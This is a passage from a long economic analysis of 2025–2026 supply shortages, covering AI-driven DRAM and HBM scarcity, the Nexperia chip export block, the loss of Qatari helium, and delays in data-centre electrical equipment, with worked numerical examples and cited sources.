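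Memory makers had only recently come out of the slump of 2022–2023. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S of S&P Global Mobility write that DRAM makers did not foresee how fast AI would increase demand. In 2025, OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS equates to about 40% of world output. Although that figure is the most OpenAI may buy, agreements of this size gave every other buyer reason to expect shortages.

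### Why one gigabyte of HBM displaces three of ordinary DRAM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies mounted next to an AI processor. The dies sit on a base die, with vertical connections running through the silicon, and a sheet of silicon links the stack to the processor. Each layer has its own connections to the base, so the processor can read from all of them at once. A stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has 2,048 connections and moves up to 2 terabytes a second, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). An ordinary memory module moves 0.05 to 0.1 terabytes a second, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a report from the investment bank William Blair.

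HBM's speed requires a lot of silicon. Micron says the wafer capacity that makes one gigabyte of HBM could make three gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. By May 2026, a Micron executive was telling investors that the ratio was above three to one and rising with each generation, as Otto reports in *Micron* (2026).

Part of the reason is that the vertical connections take up room on every die. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of stacks work (0.98^12), and the manufacturer needs 27% more wafers for the same output. Taller stacks fail more often. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM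 got cheaper.

Memory makers accepted the lower output per wafer because HBM sold for three to four times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM. Since a wafer yielded a third as many bits of HBM, its revenue was equal to or up to a third higher than that of a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Naji reports that profit margins were materially higher.

Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a week and can make either 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM from each. Every wafer it switches from DRAM to HBM leaves other buyers with 3,000 fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

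| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM (GB) | HBM (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000,000 | 0 | 3,000,000 |
| 10% | 2,700,000 | 100,000 | 2,800,000 |
| 20% | 2,400,000 | 200,000 | 2,600,000 |
| 30% | 2,100,000 | 300,000 | 2,400,000 |

The loss falls unevenly. Suppose server makers normally buy 1 million gigabytes of the factory's ordinary DRAM, and makers of phones, PCs and cars share the other 2 million. If the factory moves 20% of its wafers to HBM and still fills every server order, the other buyers are left with 1.4 million gigabytes, 30% less than before. If AI also raises the servers' need for ordinary DRAM by 20%, the other buyers lose 40%.

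A 20% share is realistic, since *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) cites a projection that AI-related DRAM would take about that share of the world's wafers in 2026. CSIS gives a much larger figure, roughly 70% of all memory output going to data centres that year, probably because it counts every kind of memory in every kind of data centre. Real factories also get more bits from each wafer every year, which offsets some of the loss in the table.

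### What happened to prices

Buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and $48 by the following September, according to figures Herbst cites in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). DRAM makers took in more than $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). By comparison, worldwide sales of all memory chips totaled $165 billion in 2024.

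At $48, ordinary DRAM costs $3 a gigabit. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, a wafer of HBM, with a third as many gigabits, would earn only 33–61% as much as a wafer of DDR5. Large customers probably pay less than $48 for ordinary DRAM, but HBM can hardly explain the whole shortage any more. By late 2026, memory makers were moving their most advanced production to server memory in general, as 蘇 reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026). AI agents run partly on ordinary servers, which need large amounts of ordinary DRAM.

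### Phones, computers, graphics cards and cars

The research firm IDC kept lowering its forecast for smartphone shipments. The table draws on three IDC releases: Popal and Jeronimo's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (2026), *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) and *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). The November forecast comes from Developing Telecoms' *IDC*, the February figure for 2027 from a companion article by IDC (2026), and the December figures from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The August figure for 2027 is derived from the size of IDC's December cut.

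| Date of forecast | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

The December forecast for 2026 was milder than August's, but the one for 2027 was far worse, possibly because some phone makers had built phones early. In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that some had raised production plans despite weak sales because they expected parts to become scarcer. Measured shipments that quarter were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall IDC has recorded.

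The differences between companies suggest that memory was the main cause. In the second quarter, Apple and Samsung, which had secured their supply early, shipped 15% and 8% more phones than a year before, while Xiaomi shipped 26% fewer. In May, IDC also blamed the war between the United States and Iran for raising oil and transport costs.

The shortage affected cheap phones most. IDC reported in August that memory costs had risen by nearly 300% in a year and made up over 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones. If other parts cost the same as before, memory must have made up about 32% a year earlier, and the total cost of parts has almost doubled. If memory had made up, say, 10% of the cost of parts in an expensive phone, the same increase would add only 30%. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according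 to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Many who would have bought them live in the Middle East and Africa, where IDC's May forecast showed the steepest fall of any region, 23%.

The outlook for PCs also worsened. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) of IDC expected shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026. By December, the forecast was for a 13.9% fall in 2026 and a further 11.2% fall in 2027, which would bring the market to its lowest level since 2005.

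Graphics cards use their own type of DRAM. AI chips account for most of the demand for the newest version, GDDR7. Its output is limited because server memory takes up the advanced production lines. Some PC brands considered going back to the older GDDR6 to save money, but manufacturers were already phasing it out, and graphics memory prices kept rising.

Carmakers seemed better protected from the shortage. In late 2025, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected car memory to become 70–100% more expensive in 2026 without reducing vehicle production, because carmakers could get the chips if they matched what other industries paid. The smallest cars contained about $24 of DRAM on average, so even at five times the price, memory would add less than $100 to the cost of a car. They did expect panic buying to cause occasional stoppages. DDR5 prices have since risen much further than their forecast allowed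 for. By June 2026, carmakers' trade associations had joined others in asking the American government to address the shortage.

Carmakers may face more trouble in 2028. Most cars planned for that year use older types of DRAM, which will run out however much carmakers pay, according to the same forecast. Redesigning the electronics takes up to two years. The forecast is probably too absolute, because Micron said in December 2025 that it was investing in a Virginia factory to keep supplying older memory to car and industrial customers.

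### Why small buyers come last

Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units a day and customers want 125. Proportional allocation would give each customer 80% of its order. But if customers who want 60 units have binding contracts, they receive all 60, and the other customers, who want 65, share the remaining 40, or 62% of their orders. If the contract customers are entitled to another 10 units, the others get only 46%.

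IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders account for about half of DRAM and storage-chip capacity, and SK Hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The terms favour companies with a lot of cash. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Micron had signed 16 five-year agreements under which customers must pay for the agreed amount whether or not they take it. Customers put up $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit. Nine of them were smaller automotive suppliers, but a maker of $100 phones can't easily pay years in advance.

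The agreements also set a maximum price. TrendForce estimates that such caps apply to nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Customers with a cap have less reason to cut back on memory when it becomes scarcer, so the remaining buyers have to make most of the cuts, and their price has to rise further before they do.

An ordinary contract offers less protection. Gerry Chen, head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said in November that it could not get enough chips under its contracts. It bought the rest on the open market for 30–50% more. Han reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce found that total shipments were still growing. Both may be right if Han's sources meant the supply left for buyers like Team Group.

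### How this shortage differs from 2021

In both the 2021 chip shortage and the memory shortage, customers in a more profitable market took capacity that others had counted on. In 2021, though, carmakers had made their position worse by cancelling orders, and a storm and a fire then closed factories that had no spare capacity. Phone makers did nothing comparable before the memory shortage, and no accident started it.

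Buyers of memory also have more ways to cope. In 2021 a carmaker short of control chips could rarely build cars without them, but a phone maker can fit 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 12. Phone makers have raised prices, fitted less memory, withdrawn cheap models and concentrated on their most important markets, according to Counterpoint Research, quoted by IANS in *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). PC makers can buy cheaper modules, which are slower because they use only one of DDR5's two data channels. Because manufacturers can adapt, fewer production lines stop without warning, though more people go without a new phone. High prices also made carmakers economise during the lithium shortage.

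The memory shortage will probably last longer than the general chip shortage, which turned into a surplus about a year and a half after it began. IDC does not expect relief in memory until the second half of 2028, nearly three years after the shortage started. But memory makers have a much stronger incentive to invest than makers of car chips did, because car chips earned too little to pay for new factories. Micron raised its planned investment for fiscal 2026 in steps from $18 billion to $27 billion, and plans $45 billion for 2027.

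### Scarcity until 2030 or another surplus?

Memory companies expect the shortage to last. Chen does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, and SK Hynix has said 2030. Micron told investors in June that it could not yet see when supply would catch up. These companies profit from customers' fear of running out, but their main argument, that adding capacity takes years, is easy to check. Micron's first new Idaho factory should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, its second should open at the end of 2028, and its New York factory will not add supply until 2030. Cleanrooms are taking longer to build everywhere, and each new generation of HBM needs more wafer capacity per gigabyte. IDC says new capacity will probably serve AI and servers first.

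Sceptics point to the industry's history. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that memory booms have always ended once such supply arrived. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk. Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst who recommends Micron's shares, says a surplus could develop even while AI keeps growing, because high prices reduce sales of phones and cars, and the memory those products would have used eventually adds to the surplus.

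On 3 December 2026, TrendForce said prices of older phone memory and storage chips could start falling earlier in 2027 than it had expected, partly because phone makers had cut production. Price increases have also slowed more generally. TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. The 2027 forecasts still compound to a rise of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

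Slower price increases do not prove that memory is becoming easier to get. TrendForce attributes the slowdown at the end of 2026 to contract price caps and to phone and PC makers that can barely afford to pay more. PC makers were still buying in the fourth quarter despite weak sales, because they expected supply to tighten in 2027. Some of today's demand is therefore stockpiling, as it was in 2021, and will disappear when buyers no longer fear a shortage.

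The case for scarcity through 2027 is strong, because hardly any new factory can deliver much before then. Forecasts of scarcity until 2030 are much weaker, because they depend on AI companies increasing their spending for four more years. Long-term contracts may soften a slump for the sellers. The minimum prices in Micron's contracts would give it higher gross margins than it had in the best quarter of any earlier boom. But if AI companies had to take more memory under contract than they needed, they would stop buying on the open market, and prices would fall there first.

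### Higher costs and longer waits for AI servers

AI companies caused much of the shortage and now face higher memory prices as a result. Arya estimates that memory makes up about 35% of spending on AI infrastructure. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory and storage chips at 47% of the large cloud companies' total investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

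TrendForce also expects that investment to grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. For every $100 the companies invested in 2025, they would invest $198 in 2026, including $93 in memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 in memory. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027. That fall is hard to reconcile with plans to build many more data centres, so the 68% share for memory may well be too high. Even at Arya's 35%, a 20% rise in memory prices would make the same equipment 7% more expensive.

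Even buyers with enough money cannot always get servers on time. In the fourth quarter of 2026, cloud companies ordered more memory modules as server processors became easier to get. Memory makers could not supply the right mix of modules because they were short of components and of packaging and testing capacity, and could not easily adjust wafer production. A server maker with plenty of processors can complete only as many servers as it has memory for, just as the cabinet plant with 2,000 battery modules was limited by its 60 chips.

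## 2025–2026: what happened when Nexperia chips and Qatari helium were cut off

The memory shortage built up over months, but two other shortages began within days. In October 2025, China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company with about 5% of the world market for its main type of car chip. In March 2026, war cut off helium from Qatar, which produces about 30% of the world's supply. Nexperia's competitors would have needed to raise their output by about 5% (5 ÷ 95) to replace its chips, and the remaining helium producers by about 43% (30 ÷ 70) to replace Qatar's helium. The chip shortage still did more visible damage. Honda stopped a car plant within a month of the Chinese export block, whereas no chip factories were known to have closed for lack of helium eight months after Qatar halted production.

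### Three governments and one chipmaker

Nexperia grew out of Philips's chip division and makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. It ships more than 110 billion products a year. Nearly every electronic control unit in a modern car uses such parts, often hundreds per car, according to S&P Global Mobility. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

In autumn 2025, three governments intervened within a week. The United States already restricted exports to Wingtech, and on 29 September it extended such restrictions to companies majority-owned by a listed firm. The next day, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law unused since 1952 that lets the government block company decisions. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites concerns that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng,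 was improperly transferring assets, money and technology abroad. On 4 October, China's commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products without a licence.

An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang on 7 October and put an independent administrator in charge of almost all of Wingtech's voting rights. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the Dutch government says it played no part in the decision. But American officials had told the government that Nexperia should replace Zhang to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing cited in ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

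The Dutch minister issued his order to ensure that Europe could get Nexperia's chips in an emergency. Four days later, China blocked exports from the plants that finished most of them. The timing suggests retaliation, but the American rule came only a day before the Dutch order, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### European wafers and Chinese packaging

Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but in mid-2025 about 80% of its capacity for finished chips was in mainland China. One packaging and testing plant in Dongguan accounted for 70%. A diode from Hamburg might therefore travel to Dongguan and back before a German supplier could put it in a control unit.

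The export block stopped finished chips from leaving China. On 26 October, Nexperia also suspended wafer deliveries to its packaging plant in Dongguan, telling customers in a letter that the plant's managers had failed to pay (Malay Mail, 2025). The company then had wafers in Europe that it could not get packaged in China, while the Dongguan plant was using up its remaining wafers.

Nexperia's other packaging plants, in Malaysia and the Philippines, were too small to fill the gap. They had about 20% of its capacity, but customers outside mainland China provided 52% of its revenue. If revenue is a fair guide to the number of chips, the plants would have needed to produce 2.6 times as much to supply those customers. Nexperia planned to expand them in phases during 2026. In the meantime, it sold some wafers directly to customers, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Those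 customers presumably had to find someone else to package the wafers.

### The plants that stopped

Honda began reducing output in the United States and Canada on 27 October and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025). That was just over three weeks after the export block, so the stocks along Honda's supply chain and the shipments already on their way evidently lasted no longer than that for at least one part.

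Honda's finance chief, Eiji Fujimura, expected the company to sell 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America that financial year because of the shortage, according to WardsAuto. Honda put the cost at 150 billion yen, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Honda lowers full-year profit forecast* (2025). If the lost sales account for all of that, each unsold vehicle cost Honda about 1.4 million yen, or $9,000.

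The forecast was probably too pessimistic. It implied North American sales of 1.57 million vehicles, but Honda sold 1.605 million, according to Just Auto's *Honda reports losses in FY25 due to overhaul of BEV business*. That was about 75,000 below its earlier plan, compared with the 110,000 implied by the forecast. The shortfall is only a rough measure of the damage, because dealers can sell cars from stock and weak demand for electric cars also hurt Honda that year.

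The shortage also reached the direct suppliers. Bosch cut hours or put workers on leave at two plants in Germany and one in Portugal. DIGITIMES reported that this affected about 3,500 of the plants' 7,100 employees. It also reported that Nissan planned to build 1,400 fewer vehicles in one week at its plant in Kyushu, Japan.

Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying chips from another supplier, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. Infineon, Onsemi, Rohm and others make equivalent parts to the same industry standards, so carmakers did not need to redesign their electronics. They still had to test the replacements and check that each control unit was safe, which could take time for many parts at once.

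The damage across the industry was small. World car production rose by 3% in 2025, and S&P Global Mobility's *E/E & Semiconductor Service dataset* (2025) did not predict major disruption to production despite the Nexperia crisis. By comparison, the 2021 chip shortage removed about 11% of world output.

### Exports resumed, but wafers did not

China eased its export block in early November, after a trade deal with the United States. Nexperia pointed out that exports had resumed only through exemptions. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

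Honda had expected production to recover that month. Instead, it planned new stoppages, according to Just Auto's *Honda to pause Japan China production*. It closed its Yorii and Suzuka plants in Japan on 5 and 6 January and reduced output there for three more days, according to Jiji Press' *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025). Three plants in China were to close for five days from 29 December but did not begin to reopen until 19 January. Honda did not directly blame Nexperia for the longer closure in China, according to The Star's *Honda extends China plants suspension on chip shortage* (2026), but DIGITIMES's *Nexperia supply crisis eases as Honda and GAC restart three China plants* (2026) describes Nexperia as the main cause.

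One plausible explanation is that the bottleneck had moved from exports to wafer supply. In October, Nexperia's Chinese unit could not export the chips it had. It could by December, but it was no longer getting wafers from Europe. Nexperia disputed this explanation, estimating in November that the unit had enough wafers and finished products to last several months. It said any failure to deliver was the unit's own fault. Each side had reason to blame the other, and neither has published stock figures that would show which was right.

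Both halves of the company have since been replacing what they lost. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Nexperia said in its May *Company message* (2026) that it was supplying customers as usual in many product areas and expected the others to return to normal gradually over the year. The Chinese side has turned to Chinese wafer makers, which began early production in July and August. It expects its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

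The legal dispute has grown. In May 2026, Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia, and the court there later froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets (*China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, Yicai Global, 2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain. On 11 November, the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

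The court also allowed its appointed officials to look for new investors. Wingtech claims the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia but describe the Chinese companies as already separate in practice, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Each side is spending money to manage without the other, so the old route from Hamburg to Dongguan seems unlikely to reopen soon.

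### Why a gas plant matters to a chip factory

Chipmakers use helium mainly to control heat. Etching removes material from a wafer to form transistors, and the wafer has to stay at a constant temperature during the process. Factories blow helium across the back of the wafer because it carries heat away very well. Helium also cools the machines that print the finest circuits (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). Jong-hwan Lee, a South Korean semiconductor professor, said that helium has no substitute for cooling wafers with current methods (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Helium meets the definition of an essential input used in the lockdown models.

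Nearly all helium comes from natural gas. Helium has the lowest boiling point of any gas, so processing plants separate it by cooling natural gas until the other components turn liquid. Helium output therefore depends on how much natural gas companies process, and a plant that stops making liquefied natural gas (LNG) also stops producing helium. A higher helium price does little to increase output quickly, because few companies would process more gas just for the small amount of helium in it.

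Qatar's helium comes from Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant. War between Iran and the United States and Israel broke out at the end of February 2026, and Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying customers. More strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that the company expected would take years to repair.

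That damage alone would reduce Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%, or about 4% of world supply. Much more was lost because production halted and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Most of the lost supply could therefore return once the strait reopens and the plant restarts, but some will be missing for years.

Helium is also hard to store in transit. Ships carry it as a liquid in insulated containers that keep it cold for 35 to 48 days. After that it warms, turns back into gas and escapes through safety valves. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East in March. Other producers could not fill them, so for a time the world was short of containers as well as helium.

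East Asian chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Rare gases also include neon and argon, so the figure for helium alone may differ.

Other countries then made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia, another large producer, imposed temporary export controls in April, and China had temporarily banned exports by July. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

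### What people expected and what happened

The table compares expectations reported in March and June with what had happened by early November. Most of the later evidence comes from Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

| Date | Expectation | By early November |
|---|---|---|
| March | Consultant Phil Kornbluth: the shortage will hit within a few weeks, but chipmakers will be near the front of the queue | Higher prices and some restricted deliveries, but no known factory closures |
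| March | Jong-hwan Lee: Samsung and SK Hynix probably have several months' stock | Unknown, since neither company would discuss its stocks in March |
| March | SK Hynix: almost no chance that the company will be affected | No known halt |
| March | TSMC: no significant impact for now | No known halt |
| June | Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan: helium is an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips | Server makers were waiting for memory, but not because of any known helium shortage |

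The warnings were reasonable at the time. If a South Korean factory had three months of helium in stock and lost 65% of its deliveries in early April, after the last containers from Qatar arrived, its stock would last 4.6 months (3 ÷ 0.65), until mid-August. Six months of stock would last until early January 2027.

Several chipmakers' results also suggest that production continued. DRAM makers had record sales in the third quarter. High prices explain much of that, but TrendForce found that total shipments were still growing during the memory shortage. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had three helium suppliers, and only one had restricted deliveries.

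The evidence that no factory closed is still fairly weak. Marketplace's source was Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor at Washington University in St. Louis, who had not heard of any closures. SK Hynix and TSMC gave their reassurances in March, before the shortage could have reached them. A few idle etching machines are also much easier to hide than a closed car assembly line, and a chipmaker need not disclose them. The evidence suggests that chipmakers avoided large stoppages, but it doesn't rule out small losses of output.

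### Why chipmakers coped better than Honda

The most important difference was probably how easily buyers could switch suppliers. Nothing can replace helium on the back of a wafer, but American helium can replace Qatari helium once a supplier has purified it to the same standard. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July all three were getting more of their helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else. Nexperia's chips also had close equivalents, but each one had to pass tests before it could go into a car. German industry's experience with Russian gas was similar to the helium buyers'.

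However, switching suppliers does not create more helium, so if chipmakers kept their full supply while the world lost 30%, other users had to manage with less. According to Kornbluth, helium suppliers favour critical users such as chipmakers and hospitals in a shortage. Suppose these users normally need 40 of every 100 units (an invented share) and only 70 remain. If they receive all 40, everyone else shares 30 units instead of 60 and loses half. If suppliers instead cut everyone by the same proportion, all users would lose 30%, and chip factories would have had to save helium or draw on their stocks.

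Chipmakers can also pay more for helium than most other users, because it makes up a small part of the cost of a chip. If helium were 0.5% of a factory's costs (an assumed figure), a tripling of its price would raise total costs by 1%. The same increase would double the costs of a balloon seller who spends half of their budget on helium. But only about 2% of helium is normally sold on the open market, where the daily price is set. Most buyers depend on long-term contracts and on how their supplier treats them.

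Honda would surely also have paid several times the normal price for a few missing diodes, but paying more could not lift an export ban or shorten a safety test.

Stocks gave both carmakers and chipmakers some time. Honda's lasted about three weeks, while the Korean memory makers probably had several months' supply. Helium buyers also had more warning, because containers that left Qatar before the halt kept arriving for several weeks. Chipmakers also know in advance that they will need helium, while carmakers have to guess which part will run short.

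Recycling could make such a stock last much longer. If the Korean factory with three months' supply captured and reused half of its helium, it would need to buy only 50% of the usual amount. Since it still received 35%, its stock would have to cover just 15% and would last 20 months instead of 4.6. Hayes says users can redesign equipment to recycle helium or use less of it, but it is unclear how much chipmakers have saved this way since March.

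The length of the shortages does not explain why Honda suffered more, because China's block on Nexperia chips lasted only about a month, while Qatar's helium was still cut off in early November. A long shortage gives buyers more time to adapt but also uses up their stocks, so the second half of the helium shock could be worse than the first.

Two cases are too few to measure how much each factor mattered. Easier switching, higher priority, larger stocks and more warning all favoured chipmakers at once. They were also unusually rich in 2026 because of AI demand. In a year like 2023, when memory companies were losing money, they might have been less willing to outbid other buyers for helium.

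### The new dependence on American helium

Asian chipmakers replaced Qatari helium partly by relying more on the United States, another concentrated supplier. Wang (2026) warned of this in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. If the United States stopped or reduced exports now, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would all have to look for other helium at the same time. Titton's model predicts the same kind of problem when each firm reduces its own risk by choosing the safest supplier.

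Buyers would have few alternatives, because Qatar can't yet deliver normally, Russia and China have shown that they will restrict exports, and American and European sanctions already exclude Russian helium from many markets. Production within the United States is also concentrated. Wyoming alone provides about 20% of world supply, according to Marketplace, so an accident that shut a gas plant there for a long time could affect chip factories across the Pacific.

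Depletion is a more distant concern than a government deciding to keep scarce helium at home. The United States produced 81 million cubic metres in 2025 and has an estimated 8.5 billion recoverable, enough for about a century at that rate. On 23 October 2026, the US Energy Department classified helium as a critical material, citing its role in making semiconductors and the risk of disruption. The listing provides for more federal financing and closer monitoring, not export limits (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). But an American official described helium as a possible "single point of failure" for industries the country wants to build at home, and in a deeper shortage those industries would probably ask to be served first.

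New production could reduce the risk, and one company plans another helium and gas processing plant in Wyoming. A public reserve could supply helium faster. The United States had one in Texas, but Congress decided in 2013 to privatise it, and the government completed the sale to the gas company Messer in 2024, two years before Qatar's exports stopped.

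## 2025–2026: the equipment, batteries and workers that data centres wait for

Chip factories kept running in 2026 despite the loss of Qatari helium, but AI chips also need buildings with power and cooling. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency warned that grids may not cope with all the planned buildings. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the agency's count of 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (GW), which is roughly Britain's peak demand and averages about 540 megawatts (MW) per site.

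### The last item to arrive

In a factory, the scarcest essential input limits how much the plant can make. On a building site, the slowest one determines when the site can open:

opening date = latest delivery date of any essential item + time to install and test

Suppose a developer orders everything on the day construction starts. The building takes 15 months, the switchgear 14 and the main transformer, which lowers the grid's voltage, 30. Installation and testing then take four months. The site opens after 34 months, and finishing the building sooner would not help. If the developer had ordered the transformer 15 months before construction started, the site would open after 19 months. (All these numbers are invented.)

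Actual waits vary widely. The table combines figures from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026) and Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. The Digital Watch article summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Introl is a vendor, so its switchgear figure is the least reliable.

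| Item | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | IEA |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | IEA |
| Transformer | 2–3 years on average | IEA |
| High-power transformer | Up to 5 years | Digital Watch |
| Switchgear | 45–80 weeks | Introl |

High-power transformers already took 24 to 30 months to deliver before 2020, so the average wait has probably grown less than the five-year figure suggests. But AI companies now want to finish a site in under 18 months.

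Transformers need special steel for their cores, but a much smaller part, an insulated connector called a bushing, delays many of the largest ones. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for bushings used with the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. Makers of electrical equipment need two or three years to expand. Hitachi Energy announced a new American plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

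Grid connections are slow partly because there are so many applications. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and her colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis consider 311 GW of the data-centre requests speculative. Like the duplicate chip orders of 2021, these requests lengthen the queue and hide how much customers need. Texas has since introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000 and requires applicants to prove that they control the site. Speculative filings have slowed.

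Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas. They then have to wait for turbines, orders for which rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. They also need more turbines than it takes to meet their average load, because they have no grid to draw on when a turbine fails or demand jumps. The IEA calculates that on-site capacity has to exceed demand by 30–70%, so a 100 MW data centre needs 130–170 MW of generators.

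Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data centre's cost. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI site, including its servers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, so a 100 MW site costs $4–5 billion. If the owner has already paid for everything, and assuming capital costs 10% a year, a six-month wait for a transformer costs $200–250 million in financing alone. Large buyers can therefore afford to pay a large premium for earlier delivery.

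Manufacturers allocate production partly through deposits. Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. The largest cloud companies also order transformers and switchgear long before construction starts. Small developers without the cash to do this wait longer, just as makers of cheap phones wait longer for memory.

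Imports from China have eased the transformer shortage in the United States. American buyers imported fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Digital Watch cites. These imports also expose data-centre construction to the kind of export block that stopped Honda's plant in Mexico.

### Why AI servers need batteries beside them

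Thousands of processors that train one AI model tend to calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of a data centre's rated server load within a second. At a site with 100 MW of servers, that would be like switching tens of thousands of homes on and off. Generators cannot adjust their output that quickly, and the resulting changes in voltage can disturb the servers.

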